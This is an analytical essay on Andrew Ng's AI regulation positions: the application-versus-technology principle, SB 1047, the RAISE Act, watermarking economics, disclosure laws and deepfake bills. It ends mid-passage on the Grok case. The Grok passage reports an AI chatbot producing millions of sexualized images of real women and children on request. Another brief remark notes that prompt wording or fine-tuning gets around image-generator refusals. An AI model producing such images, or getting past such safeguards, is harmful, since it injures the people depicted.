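# Andrew Ng's support for watermarking and transparency for AI-generated content

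## Ng's distinction between AI applications and AI technology

Andrew Ng is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who has campaigned since at least 2023 against laws that put duties on the makers of large AI models. But he has backed watermarks on AI-generated content, disclosure by companies with very large audiences, and penalties for sexual deepfakes, the subject of the DEFIANCE Act in the US Congress. He separates the laws he supports from those he opposes by distinguishing between AI applications and AI technology.

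Ng's career gives his views weight with lawmakers. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, notes that Ng helped start Google Brain, an AI research group, and the online-course company Coursera. He also worked with Dario Amodei and Sam Altman before they ran Anthropic and OpenAI. He also has money at stake. He founded DeepLearning.AI, which sells AI courses and publishes his letters in its newsletter, *The Batch*, and he is managing general partner of AI Fund, which invests in young AI companies. Ng (2023), in *Keep Open Source Free!*, disclosed one such investment, WhyLabs, which had helped make a course on the safety of AI products. Companies that build on other people's models gain when good models are cheap and easy to get. A law that slowed the release of such models could cost him money, so his descriptions of such laws need checking against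 the text.

An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. A foundation model is a large model that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to many uses. The most capable foundation models of their time are called frontier models. An open-weights model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change, though Ng usually says "open source". An application is a product or use that someone builds on a model, such as a chat service. A deepfake is realistic synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say.

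### The motor and the blender

Ng set out his principle most fully in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023), written for a December 2023 forum on AI risk. He starts from the premise that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, with so many uses that it is hard to say what it is good for.

Ng's example of a technology is Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor. A blender or an electric car containing that motor is an application. The danger depends on what the motor is attached to, so a regulator who looks only at the motor has little basis for writing rules. A regulator can instead examine the blender or the car, list its benefits and the ways it can hurt people, and write rules accordingly.

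Ng sees the same pattern in AI. Engineers write software and have it learn from data. While the result is being tested in a data center, where no end user can reach it, Ng considers it technology, "essentially a piece of math". It becomes an application when engineers use it to build software for a particular purpose, such as medical diagnosis. Lawmakers can then ask what they want from the product, such as that a medical device be safe or that software that decides on loans not discriminate.

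This definition conflates two tests, whether end users can reach the system and whether it has a particular purpose. The tests give the same result for a model inside a company's data center. They give different results for an open-weights model, which anyone can use but nobody has yet built into anything. Ng defends the free release of such models as technology, so in practice he relies on the purpose test.

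Ng also uses the motor to argue against judging a model by its size. Regulators who want to single out the most powerful models usually count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, as a White House executive order had just done when Ng spoke. He grants that a 100-horsepower electric car motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower motor from a powerful blender. But either could go into a dangerous medical device, run machinery in a bioweapons lab or power an armed drone, and he says it makes sense to regulate the devices and the weapons. Likewise, he argues, a small model can give bad medical advice or generate disinformation, as a large one can.

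That is a good argument against using compute to decide whether a given use is dangerous. It is weaker against the worry behind most compute thresholds, that some dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models. Motors of every size turn a shaft, but a model with more training may be able to do things that a smaller one cannot do at all. In that case, regulators can use model size to decide which models to examine, even if they cannot use it to predict what they will find.

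### Reach as a second measure of risk

Ng wants the rules for an AI application to depend on its risk, which varies with the kind of product and the number of people it serves. Possible harms range from misinformation from a chat system to death from a medical device. He wrote that a generative AI company chatting with 100 million users poses much greater risk than a research project testing on 100. He compared this with US workplace-safety rules, which demand more of large employers than of small ones. Companies with many users can usually afford compliance staff, and a startup with 100 users could grow before the heavier duties applied.

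Ng gave the two figures as illustrations and proposed no formula or cut-off. Reach is a good measure for harms that grow with the audience, such as disinformation, but a poor one where a single user could do great damage. A product with 100 users is dangerous if one of them is trying to make a bioweapon. Ng argued separately that AI advice on making a bioweapon resembles AI advice on winning an Olympic medal, because the hard part is the work that follows. He also expected an early warning, because drug companies would be producing new cures cheaply before a small terrorist group could make a capable pathogen.

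### What the principle rules out

Ng's distinction leads him to oppose laws that regulate a model before anyone has built a product on it. In *Keep Open Source Free!* he praised the European Union's AI Act for its treatment of applications, such as software that sorts job applicants, but objected to its reporting requirements for developers of foundation models.

He also thinks that people have greatly exaggerated the catastrophes these duties are meant to prevent. For the Senate he sketched an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within 100 years. He gave less than 1 in 1,000 to a leading system going rogue with a goal that involves wiping out humanity, less than 1 in 100 to other systems failing to catch it, and less than 1 in 100 to it gaining the means:

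1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one already takes the earlier steps into account. If the leading systems share a flaw because their makers train them in similar ways, the others are less likely to stop one that goes rogue, and the second figure is too low. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, but he also described the risk as vanishingly small.

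Ng told the Senate that large companies that would rather not compete with open-source software hype fears about AI to win licensing or reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He added that some non-profits raise money on the same fears, but acknowledged that some people are sincerely worried. According to Constantin, he told Bloomberg TV in September 2026 that the industry was again stoking fears of catastrophe to shape regulation. In his opening letter in The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026), he repeated the point about fear-mongering and acknowledged that AI's power leaves "real problems to solve".

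#### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", chiefly mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks, or crimes by a model with little human oversight, that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of doing so.

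Ng (2025), in *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation*, called these requirements ambiguous or technically infeasible, and compared the bill to holding a hammer's maker liable for what someone does with the hammer. The comparison leaves out the bill's standard of fault. Developers owed "reasonable care", and a court would have considered how good a developer's protocol was and how it compared with other developers' protocols. A customer's misuse alone would not have made the developer liable.

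The objection is stronger for open-weight models. The developer's duties extended to "derivatives", including copies that other people had fine-tuned (trained further) below a set limit or had combined with other software. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so the developer would have had to judge in advance what other people might build with them. The shutdown duty was less of a concern for open-source developers because, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, it applied only to models that developers themselves control. The analysis also rejected the complaint that the bill was onerous, since the required risk assessments broadly matched what the large developers already claimed to do.

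Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for reasons similar to Ng's. Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out the most expensive models, even though smaller specialized ones might be as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he also wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, which differs considerably from Ng's view. In the 30 days before the veto, he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI, including laws on deepfakes and watermarking (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024).

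The fight over SB 1047 fits poorly with the accusation that large firms use safety law against their rivals. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Most of the big names were therefore on Ng's side, though some of these firms may still have welcomed a different law, such as the federal licensing he had warned of in 2023.

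#### New York's RAISE Act

Ng made much the same complaint about New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In July 2025, after the legislature had passed it but before Governor Kathy Hochul had decided whether to sign it, he wrote that it would hamper open source "without making anyone meaningfully safer". Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the amendments replaced thresholds based on compute cost with a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, and lowered the penalties. Ng's criticism therefore applies to the earlier version. The table compares the amended text, from the New York State Senate, with the bill that Newsom vetoed.

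| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, as amended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training compute, plus some fine-tuned versions | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers | All developers of such models | All, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish, with redactions | Same, for large developers only |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a public report on the model |
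| Shutdown capability | Required for models the developer controls | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required; large developers must describe how they use third parties |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest civil penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, for violations that cause or threaten serious harm | $1 million, then $3 million |

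New York's law now mostly requires companies to make disclosures and follow plans they write themselves. It still identifies models by compute, the measure Ng compared to horsepower, but revenue now determines which companies carry most of the burden. Revenue is closer to Ng's own idea of reach, because a company with $500 million in sales generally has many customers and can pay for compliance.

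The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to its official text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Large developers must register by the same day. The state opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

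Ng would have preferred states to wait. In the July 2025 letter, he regretted that Congress had dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and suggested that a two-year pause on only the worst proposals might have passed. He was pleased that Texas legislators had narrowed a similar bill to specific areas of application.

### The June 2026 letter

A year later, Ng accepted a measure aimed at models themselves, an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to their models, and it disclaims mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported that access can begin up to 30 days before wider release.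 According to a legal summary on Mondaq, two federal security agencies will use classified benchmark tests to decide which models the scheme covers.

In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, Ng (2026) called the order "a close call" but "a reasonable compromise". He reached this view because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that he considered a significant step forward in finding security flaws in code. He expects such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can patch the flaws they find. Until then, a well-funded attacker, such as a nation state, may find flaws in systems whose owners could not afford to look for them. He called this "a legitimate risk" and wanted a proportionate response.

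This softens the principle somewhat. By Ng's definitions, an unreleased frontier model is technology, and he now welcomes a scheme for the government to examine one before anyone has built a product on it. The danger he describes also comes from what the model can do, whatever product uses it, and the motor analogy largely fails to account for that.

Ng conceded less on the law itself. The framework he endorsed relies on developers sharing their models voluntarily and places no new duty on them. He had also raised the worry before, describing in his Senate statement a nation state using advanced AI to attack a regional bank. He still opposes burdensome rules for model makers and unreasonable liability when other people misuse their models. He pointed out that many US states require hundreds of hours of training before someone may braid hair for money, and he would rather have no rules on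 hair braiding than those.

Ng thanked David Sacks, a presidential adviser, for helping to keep the order reasonable. Mitchell (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump had put off signing a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. The policy analyst Dean Ball called even the narrower order a mistake that prepares the ground for licensing models, according to reactions collected in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. If Ball is right, Ng has approved the first stage of a policy he has opposed since 2023.

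## Ng's case for watermarking and for disclosure by large companies

In July 2023, Ng praised voluntary promises that AI companies had made to the White House, mainly because they included watermarking. A watermark is a signal in generated text, images, audio or video that software can detect but people usually cannot see or hear. Months earlier, Ng had predicted that companies would not adopt watermarks. In June 2026, he similarly accepted a voluntary scheme for frontier models.

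### Why Ng expected companies to refuse

In early 2023, teachers feared that students would hand in text from ChatGPT as their own, and scammers were using cloned voices to cheat people out of money. Ng considered watermarks as a remedy in The Batch's *Watermarking is a No-Go*. He thought the technology was good enough. OpenAI had talked about a watermark for ChatGPT's text, and companies could invisibly mark images and audio too. He expected watermarks to make it harder to pass off AI output as human work, though some people would find ways to erase them. He had less faith in software such as GPTZero, which had a high error rate when guessing from the writing alone whether a machine produced it.

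Ng objected that many companies were racing to sell text, image and voice generators, and that any company that marked its output would put itself at a competitive disadvantage, even if society gained. It would lose customers who have a reason to hide where their content came from. Ng's examples were a student cheating on homework and a marketer who wants web pages to rank highly in a search engine that penalizes generated text.

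To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose providers A and B have 100 customers each, and 10 of each provider's customers would leave a watermarked service if an unmarked one existed. Suppose also that there may be a third provider, C, which has 100 customers and never watermarks, and that customers who leave divide evenly among the unmarked services.

| Who watermarks | A's customers | B's customers | C's customers |
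| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither A nor B, no C | 100 | 100 | – |
| A only, no C | 90 | 110 | – |
| A and B, no C | 100 | 100 | – |
| Neither A nor B, with C | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A only, with C | 90 | 105 | 105 |
| A and B, with C | 90 | 90 | 120 |

If A and B are the only providers, A always does better by not watermarking. It has 100 customers instead of 90 if B does not watermark, and 110 instead of 100 if B does. The same is true of B, so neither watermarks, although both could do so together without losing customers. If they agree to watermark, each can still gain 10 customers by breaking the agreement. The agreement is stable only if a company would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from those customers.

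C makes the agreement much harder to keep. A and B now each lose 10 customers even if both keep their word. When A keeps its word, B has 90 customers if it also keeps its word and 105 if it cheats, so the gain from cheating rises from 10 to 15.

Some evidence suggests the effect is large. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on internal OpenAI documents. OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users in April 2023, and nearly 30% said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival did not. Using a service less is milder than leaving it, and people do not always do what they say in surveys. But in another survey that month, people worldwide favored an AI detection tool by four to one. This is roughly the conflict Ng described, in which the public would like to detect AI content but a company that helps them risks losing business.

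Ng considered two solutions and had little hope for either. A company with a near-monopoly could watermark without losing many customers, but he did not want a monopoly. A country could require watermarks by law, but he thought providers in other countries would probably keep selling unmarked output, as C does in the example.

That second prediction now looks too pessimistic, at least for a large market. According to *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the American company Anthropic is watermarking text from its Claude models to comply with European Union law. It is doing so worldwide because it lacks a durable way to limit the watermarks by region.

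Ng concluded in 2023 that people would often be unable to tell human-made content from AI-generated content, and that schools and biometric security systems would have to adapt. He also warned that some companies would talk about developing watermarks but never use them.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. In the fifth, the companies promised to develop "robust provenance, watermarking, or both" for AI-generated audio and visual content. Provenance here means a record of how a file was made, which can be attached to the file as metadata. The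 companies also promised tools for checking whether content came from their own systems. The watermark or provenance record had to identify the service or model, but it did not have to identify the user.

Ng responded the following week in *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments!*, published in The Batch. He found most of the promises so vague that the White House and the companies could declare success without doing much new. The watermarking promise was concrete enough to check, and he was "pleasantly surprised" to see it, since a company can lose users by adding watermarks. He still thought watermarking was technically feasible and that many companies would not want to do it. But the government was now pressing all the major companies to act together, which reduced the competitive pressure against it.

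The companies could still gain by breaking their word. Davis Wright Tremaine found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement, though the firm noted that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sometimes treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. Ng saw the pledge as a test of whether the White House's soft approach to regulation worked. He proposed looking back after three or six months to see which companies had:

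- built a robust watermarking system;
- built a weak one that customers could easily get around, for example by paying for unmarked output;
- built no system for identifying AI-generated content.

He did not say what the government should do about companies in the last group, or whether their failure would justify a law. He asked readers how people could hold the companies and the government to the commitments.

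The pledge was narrower than Ng's account of it. He described it as a promise that users would know when content is AI-generated, and his examples of why companies might resist were about text, such as marketing copy written by a language model. But the companies had promised to mark only audio and visual content. A company could keep its promise without marking its chatbot's text, so the pledge did not address the incentive in Ng's examples. It did cover cloned voices, one of Ng's worries earlier that year, unless listeners could readily tell them from real ones. The later EU law does cover text, according to the wording quoted by CREATe, a research center at the University of Glasgow.

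Ng's deadline also fit the pledge poorly. The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and, for images, DALL-E 2. A company that released no such model within six months had nothing to mark by the time Ng wanted to look back, and a company that stayed behind the leaders might never have had to mark anything. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, a version from September 2023, instead compares a new model with the same company's most advanced one. Both versions let companies choose provenance over watermarking, so a company could have kept its promise with metadata alone. People can strip metadata from a file, and Ng might reasonably have called that a weak system.

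In January 2024, about six months after the pledge, The Batch's *AI Invades Consumer Products, OpenAI's Platform Play, Watermarks for Synthetic Media* reported that the top AI companies had not settled on a common standard. In an unsigned comment, the newsletter's editors still worried that watermarking would be a competitive disadvantage. They did not assess the seven companies against Ng's three outcomes.

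Ng asked for watermarking only in proprietary systems. He thought it would be very difficult to enforce in open-source systems, since users can change the software to turn it off. This exemption is realistic, but it leaves a provider like C in the market. A marketer who dislikes watermarks can use an open model, and the companies that keep their promise lose that customer. How much this matters depends on how good and convenient the open models are. Ng did not discuss whether the exemption would bring back the competitive pressure he hoped the pledge would reduce.

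### Compulsory disclosure by companies with large audiences

Ng went further on disclosure, which he wanted governments to make compulsory. He wrote in The Batch's *What Lawmakers Need to Know About AI* in mid-2023 that countries need to "compel large AI companies to disclose their activities in detail". He favored regulation but said that few regulators knew enough to write it well. He thought that, at best, a few people in the world knew how AI-driven political advertising was affecting elections, whether any social media company was contributing to genocide, or what chatbots were producing and how it influenced people. He worried that regulators would talk to some executives and academics and think they understood. Without better information, they would also find it hard to resist lobbyists who wanted laws that block competitors.

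Ng compared disclosure by large companies to financial reporting. Many countries require publicly traded companies to publish detailed accounts, and though companies may find this intrusive, it builds trust in the financial system. For AI, he imagined large companies measuring, or letting independent organizations measure, how much of each kind of content they deliver to different groups. A company might report how much material for and against a social issue it showed users in one region. It would publish only totals, to protect individual privacy.

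The task is harder than the comparison suggests, because accountants have shared rules for what counts as revenue or debt, but no comparable rule exists for deciding which side of a social issue a chatbot's answer is on. A company that sorted its own chatbot's answers could choose categories that made it look good, which is a reason to prefer Ng's other option of independent analysis. He left the details to be worked out.

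In his Senate statement that December, Ng tied the demand for disclosure to a product's reach. He noted that the public had learned about many of social media's problems through whistleblowers, investigative journalists, academic studies and luck. Sometimes a company does not know the effects of its own product. For years, he wrote, YouTube tuned its recommendations to keep people engaged, and even its employees were not broadly aware that this amplified hateful content. He worried that AI apps simulating a boyfriend or girlfriend might manipulate users into falling in love and then profit from the attachment, without anyone outside the company finding out.

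Ng called the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA) a good step. He wanted Congress to extend it from social media companies to "any company that delivers content to a large audience". Office of Senator Chris Coons' *The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023), the summary that Ng linked to, describes three main measures:

- Independent researchers could propose studies to the National Science Foundation, a US research agency. If it approved a study, the platform would have to supply the data, subject to privacy and security protections.
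- Social media companies could not sue public-interest researchers for using software to collect public posts, if the researchers protected users' privacy. Companies could still try to block the collection by technical means.
- Platforms would publish information about viral posts, advertisements and who saw them, and the content they removed or restricted. Twice a year they would also describe the data behind their ranking and recommendation algorithms.

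The 2023 bill covered platforms with at least 50 million monthly US users, according to MediaPost's *Senators Reintroduce Bill Requiring Platforms To Share Data With Researchers*. The FTC would have written the privacy and security rules for the research program, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate*.

PATA has not become law. Its sponsors released a draft in 2021, introduced it in 2022 and reintroduced it in June 2023. LegiScan's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023) shows that the Senate sent that bill to its commerce committee, where it stayed. Senators Chris Coons and Bill Cassidy have since introduced it again, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026). The new version is still about social media companies,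 so the sponsors have not taken up Ng's extension.

Extending PATA to chatbots would require more than changing a definition. Most chatbot conversations are private, so researchers could collect little from public pages, and there is no obvious equivalent of a viral post. Providing access through the National Science Foundation would be easier, but the privacy protections would have to be stronger because people tell chatbots things they would never post. Ng's wording is also so broad that, taken literally, it covers newspapers and streaming services. Requiring newspapers to share data with government-approved researchers would raise questions about press freedom that he did not address.

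### Laws on disclosure by frontier developers

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) also requires disclosure, but of different information. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers developers of models above the same 10^26-operation threshold as SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. According to The Batch's *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce risk, report on a model's uses and capabilities when they release it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million.

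Ng's disclosures would show what a product delivers to its users, while the disclosures under SB 53 show how a developer handles catastrophic risk. The two approaches would often cover different companies. An extended PATA would cover a companion app that had 60 million American users and ran on another company's model, but SB 53 would not. If a developer earned billions by selling a frontier model to other businesses but had few users of its own, SB 53 would cover it and the extended PATA might not.

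Ng does not appear to have commented on SB 53 by name. The closest is an unsigned editors' comment in The Batch, which considered California's new AI laws better than the vetoed bill. The comment objected that some of the laws still put burdens on models instead of applications, and that it makes no sense to "burden with disclosure requirements" a model whose uses nobody yet knows. It did not name those laws, but SB 53 is the obvious candidate, since it identifies models by training compute. The comment resembles Ng's 2023 complaint about the EU's reporting rules, but it is not his signed opinion.

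Ng's argument for disclosure can also support SB 53. If regulators cannot write good rules about products they cannot see into, they will also struggle to write good rules about dangerous capabilities that only the developers have measured. Ng could reply that these dangers are mostly exaggerated and so do not justify the paperwork. That reply depends on his estimate of the risk and gets little support from his distinction between technology and applications.

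### Whether watermarking fits Ng's principle

Compulsory disclosure by companies with large audiences fits Ng's principle fairly well, because it applies to products that many people already use. Watermarking fits less well, because the generator's operator marks the output regardless of how the user plans to use it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release written by people could carry an AI signature if a communications team uses Claude to translate it. Someone who uses Claude to write a fake news report gets the same signature. A general duty to watermark therefore applies to harmless content as well, while Ng wants rules aimed at particular harms.

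The best reply is that a public chat service is already an application. In *Keep Open Source Free!*, Ng gave a website that uses a foundation model to offer a chat service as one example of an application. Such a service can also reach many people, which Ng thinks justifies heavier duties. On this view, a watermark is a safety feature that regulators could require of a popular product. His allowance for open-source systems also fits, since he counts openly released models as technology rather than applications, although he gave a practical reason for it.

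This reply works for ChatGPT's website but less well for models that companies sell to other software developers. Anthropic is marking output "wherever Claude is offered", as quoted by Axios, so a developer who builds a tutoring app on Claude gets text that Anthropic has already marked. By Ng's definitions, the tutoring app is the application and Claude is the technology inside it, so a law requiring that mark would impose a duty on the technology's maker.

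The reply also weakens some of Ng's other objections. If a chat service with 100 million users counts as an application, then a law requiring its owner to publish a safety plan for the service regulates an application. Ng could still object that the plan costs too much or prevents too little harm, but he could not reject it just because the company also built the model.

One could instead argue that watermarks make it easier to enforce rules against harmful uses, such as fake reviews or deceptive political videos, because they help investigators tell what AI produced. But the White House commitments don't require the mark to identify the user, so it might show which service made a video without showing who asked for it.

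Ng seems not to have addressed the problem. In his two letters on watermarking, he based his argument on the benefit to society and the cost to companies, and did not mention the distinction between applications and technology. In his Senate statement, he explained that distinction at length and asked for mandatory disclosure, but did not mention watermarks.

Ng also appears never to have backed a law requiring watermarks. In early 2023 he doubted that one country's law would work, and that July he praised a voluntary pledge and the government pressure behind it. California has since passed AB 853, which requires clear labels on AI-generated media. The Batch described that law in the same article as SB 53, without taking a position on it.

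## Deepfake bans and whether harm can be stopped at the point of use

Ng has been more willing to support laws that punish people for misusing generated content than laws that make companies mark it. In August 2024 he praised two measures that target misuse without requiring labels: the FTC's ban on fake product reviews and the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves.

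### The August 2024 letter

Ng (2024) argued in *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology* that both measures target harmful applications and leave general-purpose technology alone. Fake reviews were a problem before generative AI, but repeated wording often made them easy to spot. AI can now rephrase each one, which makes them harder to detect.

Ng was glad that the FTC was not pursuing the makers of foundation models. A company that releases an open-weights model cannot control what other people do with it. Even if a developer tried to train a model to refuse to write fake reviews, Ng did not see how it could distinguish a spammer from a real customer who wants help with an honest review. The two might type exactly the same request, and the model has no way to check whether either has used the product.

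This argument is convincing for a single request, but a company that runs a writing service sees many requests. If one account asks for 300 glowing reviews of 300 products in an afternoon, the company can guess that the reviews are fake. The argument is therefore a better defense for a developer who releases a model than for a company that serves one to customers.

The FTC acted against such a company a month after Ng's letter. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that, according to the agency, let subscribers generate deceptive reviews. JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* explains that Rytr posted no reviews itself, so the FTC relied partly on the theory that Rytr had given others the means to deceive. The settlement barred Rytr from offering any AI service that generates reviews, even to honest customers. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, wrote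 in dissent that it "threatens to turn honest innovators into lawbreakers", according to Mondaq's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*.

Ferguson later became chairman, and in December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, finding that the alleged facts did not amount to a violation. It also wrote to companies about complying with the fake-review rule. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interprets this as a shift from policing tools to policing people who publish fake reviews. That is close to Ng's position, but his distinction between technology and applications does not settle the Rytr case, because a writing assistant with paying subscribers is an application by his definition. A regulator could therefore have put duties on Rytr without regulating technology.

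Ng gave a different reason for sparing developers in the case of sexual deepfakes. Many image generators refuse to make pornography, but users can often get around this with a carefully worded prompt or, if the weights are open, by fine-tuning the model. He liked that DEFIANCE would punish people who make or distribute the images whatever tool they use, even if they draw them pixel by pixel in Microsoft Paint.

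The spammer argument is much weaker here. A request to undress the woman in a photograph reveals a good deal about what the user wants, though not whether she agreed. Some of these requests are honest. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design* cites a theory that the 2026 wave of sexualized images from the chatbot Grok began with adult performers altering pictures of themselves. But refusing all such requests would inconvenience honest users only slightly and spare other people serious harm.

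Ng has since repeated his support in general terms. In his July 2025 letter *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation*, he gave bans on non-consensual deepfake pornography and rules against misleading marketing as examples of appropriate regulation. In February 2026, after speaking at the Sundance Film Festival, he wrote in The Batch that the AI industry and Hollywood had common ground "in wanting guardrails against deepfakes". He did not endorse a particular measure or say whether he meant laws or limits built into the tools. He did not call for labels in any of these letters.

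### DEFIANCE and the Take It Down Act

DEFIANCE is still not law. The Senate passed it shortly before Ng's 2024 letter, but the House did not. The Senate passed it again on January 13, 2026. The bill then stalled in the House, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online, returned to Congress on November 17 to ask for a vote. The campaign group Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if the House does not vote before it breaks in December.

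The DEFIANCE Act would let a victim sue anyone who knowingly made a sexually explicit deepfake, shared it, requested and received it, or kept it intending to share it. The defendant must have known that the victim did not consent, or recklessly disregarded whether the victim consented. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and victims would have at least ten years to sue. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a label identifying the image as fake is no defense. A watermark would not help the defendant either, because the image harms the person shown even if no viewer is fooled.

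Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025. Crowell & Moring's *Federal and State Regulators Target AI Chatbots and Intimate Imagery* (2025) explains that the act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated images. Since May 19, 2026, websites and apps must remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. The FTC enforces this requirement and warned a dozen websites in May 2026. Its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims where to complain.

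As Baldocchi points out, Take It Down gives victims a way to get images removed but no damages. DEFIANCE would add damages. Neither requires a company to stop its image generator from making deepfakes.

### The case for duties on toolmakers

Penalties for users work only if someone can find the user and enforce them. A person who makes a deepfake may be anonymous, live abroad or have no money to pay damages. Even if Hilton could identify everyone behind 100,000 images, she probably couldn't sue them all. By the time a court acts, other people may have copied the image many times. A company that offers the tool is easier to find, and one change to its software can affect all its users.

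In February 2024, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and other researchers and executives signed an open letter asking for more regulation of deepfakes. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organized the letter (Tong, 2024, *‘AI godfather’, others urge more deepfake regulation in open letter*). The signatories wanted criminal penalties for people who knowingly create or spread harmful deepfakes, which is similar to what Ng supports, but they also wanted the law to require AI companies to prevent their products from making such deepfakes.

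Some duties of this kind are easy to reconcile with Ng's principle. In the month he wrote about DEFIANCE, San Francisco sued the owners of more than a dozen popular websites that made or distributed sexual deepfakes. These sites are plainly applications, and Crowell & Moring report that several went offline or settled. Texas also forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of making sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent. The ban therefore doesn't cover a tool that its maker also intends for legitimate uses. In July 2025, Ng welcomed the final version of the law that contains this ban, so he has already spoken well of a law that binds some toolmakers.

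The main disagreement is about general-purpose models, especially open ones. Ng would not hold developers responsible, because they lose control of a model once they release it. Supporters of wider duties would require developers to act before release for the same reason. A law could require only reasonable steps, such as testing the model and removing sexual images from its training data, without punishing a developer whenever someone gets around those safeguards. It would still impose costs and legal risk on people who give models away, and it would do little about models that are already public.

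Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, argued more broadly that some risks come "irreducibly" from the model, in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee published by openparliament.ca. He said that nobody can list everything people will do with a system like ChatGPT, so regulators who deal with one application at a time are playing whac-a-mole. But he limited this claim to the more extreme risks, such as those from general-purpose models that are highly aware of their situation, and wanted application-level rules for other harms. Those other harms include sexual deepfakes, since a person decides to make each one. So even if application-level rules stopped deepfakes completely, that would not show that such rules can handle the extreme risks Harris described.

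### The Grok case

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis and sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. Elon Musk's company xAI made Grok and its image model, ran the service and owned X.

The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images with help from AI and classed 65% as sexualized, which implies about 3 million in all, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The gap between 41% and 65% is too large to be due to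 chance in a sample of that size. The Times' estimate was deliberately conservative and covered only women, while the center also counted men and children.

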